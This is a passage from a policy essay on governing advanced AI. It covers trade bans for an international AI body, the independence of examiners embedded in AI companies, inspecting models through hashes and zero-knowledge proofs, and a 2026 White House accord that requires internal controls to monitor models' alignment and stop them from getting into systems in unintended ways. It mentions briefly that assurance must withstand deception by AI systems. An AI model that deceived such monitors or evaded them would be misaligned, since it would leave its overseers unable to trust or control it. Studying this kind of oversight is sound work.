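| Stays outside | −1 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

Without the ban, each country is better off staying outside whatever the other does, so neither joins, although both would gain if both joined. With the ban, joining is better if the other country joins, but staying outside is still better if the other stays outside. The ban therefore gives both countries a reason to stay once they have joined, but it gives neither a reason to join first, and it leaves a country that joins alone worse off than it would be without the ban.

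With many countries, the size of the founding group matters. Suppose the losses from the ban are proportional to trade, and members account for a share s of a country's trade. Staying outside costs the country 4s. Joining costs it 1 for regulation, after counting its own safety benefit, plus 1 − s for the imports it gives up. It should join if 4s is greater than 2 − s, which is true when members account for more than 40% of its trade. Giving members something extra would lower the threshold. Trager and colleagues suggest sharing safe AI technology, which would help attract countries that have little AI industry to punish.

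These numbers are invented, and they would be very different for a large country. Suppose such a country has a huge home market and makes chips and models that everyone else needs. The ban might lower its payoff by only 0.5, so it would get 1.5 by staying outside and 1 by joining. If giving up the large country's products lowered the member's payoff by 4 instead of 1, the member would end up with 2 − 3 − 4 = −5. The member would do much better to drop the ban, and the large country would know that.

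Something similar happened when the European Union applied its carbon-trading scheme to foreign airlines in 2012. China told its airlines not to take part and held up orders for Airbus aircraft. The US Congress passed a law that let the government forbid American airlines to comply. That November, the EU suspended the scheme for flights to and from other continents. The EU was a bigger market than most founders of an AI body would be, and it demanded only a fairly small payment.

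The stronger version of the proposal would write the ban into each member's law, making it harder for one government to give in. But governments would face enormous pressure to repeal a law that automatically blocked American or Chinese AI from their countries' hospitals and power stations.

A ban on one product is easier to defend than a ban on all of a country's products. China and the EU both grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the American regulator did, and the United States did not treat that as an attack on its whole industry. Grid regulators could similarly refuse one version of a controller, based on evidence about that version.

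### Can the examiners stay independent?

Whoever does the checking will need people who understand the models, and most of those people work for the companies that make them. Outside assessors also depend on what the companies choose to show them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, found that even the best current AI assessments do not draw extensively on non-public information, as audits in older industries normally do. The paper proposes four levels of assurance, so that readers can tell a short test of one system from continuous checking designed to withstand deception.

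Governments can also weaken their own regulators. President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner in June 2025. His administration later proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by about 8% and removing nearly 200 posts, according to an opinion column in Fierce Network. The administration calls the agency "outdated and overly risk-averse", and the British and American complaints about nuclear costs give that view some support. But licence fees already cover more than 80% of the budget, according to the column, so the cut would save taxpayers little. Industry fees evidently don't protect a regulator if politicians still decide how much it can spend.

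One proposal is to place examiners permanently inside AI companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation describes how this might work in a fictional account of a company called Unicorn AI. In it, a team of 10 to 12 federal examiners has standing access to the company's test results and to records of who raised which concern with whom. If a safety evaluation that used to take six weeks takes two, the examiners ask why. Each quarter, they independently estimate the share of the company's research done by AI and compare it with the company's figure.

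A separate team from a national laboratory tests each new model with its own tools for 30 days before the company may use it. This separation is sensible because examiners who share a building with the company's staff for years may start to adopt the staff's views.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers start hosting such evaluators without waiting for a law. The evaluators would examine at least how the company monitors its internal AI agents, what those agents have permission to do, and whether its models are aligned. In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a dangerous model. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider it the strongest of three current bills, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. They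 also report that California unveiled proposals for independent monitors in November.

Nuclear power and banking have used resident or dedicated examiners for decades, with mixed results. The NRC bases inspectors at every operating power station and moves them on after at most seven years. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid while resident inspectors were stationed there. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors. The Federal Reserve's own review concluded that the supervisors had not done enough to make the bank fix them. Working close to a company helps examiners see problems, but they also need the skill to recognise them and a boss who will act.

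### Letting foreigners in

An inspector who can see a power station's control logic can learn how to attack the station, and one who can copy a model's weights can take away most of its value. Governments have good reason to worry about who inspectors work for. In 1999, American newspapers reported that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence for itself.

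In 2004, Brazil refused on commercial grounds to let International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors see the centrifuges at its new enrichment plant. The two sides agreed that the centrifuges would stay hidden and inspectors would check the pipes, valves and material going in and out. The agency could then find out how much uranium the plant was enriching, which was what it needed to know, without learning how the centrifuges worked.

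An AI inspector could often do the same. The operator could keep the weights on its own computer, publish their hash, and let the inspector supply test inputs and watch the outputs. A zero-knowledge proof goes further by showing mathematically that a model with a particular hash produced a particular answer, without revealing the weights. In 2024, researchers produced such a proof for one run of a 13-billion-weight language model in under 15 minutes. That is far too slow to check every command to a circuit breaker, but fast enough for spot checks.

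These methods protect the model better than the plant, because an inspector who wants to know whether a wrong command could black out a city has to study the city's grid. Nuclear operators deal with this by inspecting one another through a world association founded after the Chernobyl accident, which sends teams from other companies to each plant and keeps their reports confidential. Confidentiality makes operators more open, but it also means the public can't use the reports to check whether problems were fixed. For grids, it would make more sense for the home regulator to examine the site and show foreign inspectors its method and a summary of its findings.

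### The White House accord

The United States has so far chosen a voluntary arrangement for the companies that make the largest models. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. As Mascellino summarises it, the accord says that companies training and deploying frontier models should have four layers of control:

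- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and stop it from getting into systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure problems get fixed

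On 3 December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. They will only "aim" to hold the board meeting by then. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

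Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said companies should police themselves. Its signatories disagree about what comes next. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies "accepting responsibility". According to the accord's text, laws or regulations may eventually make sense.

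Critics object that companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments under the accord. Duball reports that Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center wants legal liability and regulation instead. Steinbock (2026), in *Why the Trump Cabinet Opted for Existential AI Risks*, asks who could make a company stop if an auditor found a dangerous ability, which the accord does not specify. A company that falsely claimed in public to follow the accord might be sued for deceiving customers or investors, but only after the damage had occurred.

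Self-policing has worked in the American nuclear industry, alongside a government regulator. Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after Three Mile Island. It inspects their plants and grades them, and the industry's insurer takes the grades into account. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where operators had slept on duty. The next year, the institute's criticism of the company running the plant helped force out the company's leaders. The political scientist Joseph Rees, who studied the institute, argued that its influence depended on having the regulator in the background.

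The accord includes a version of the institute's inspections, but no regulator backs them. It also covers only developers. Even if an auditor found that a company monitors its models well, a utility could connect one of those models to a substation without anyone checking which breakers it can open.
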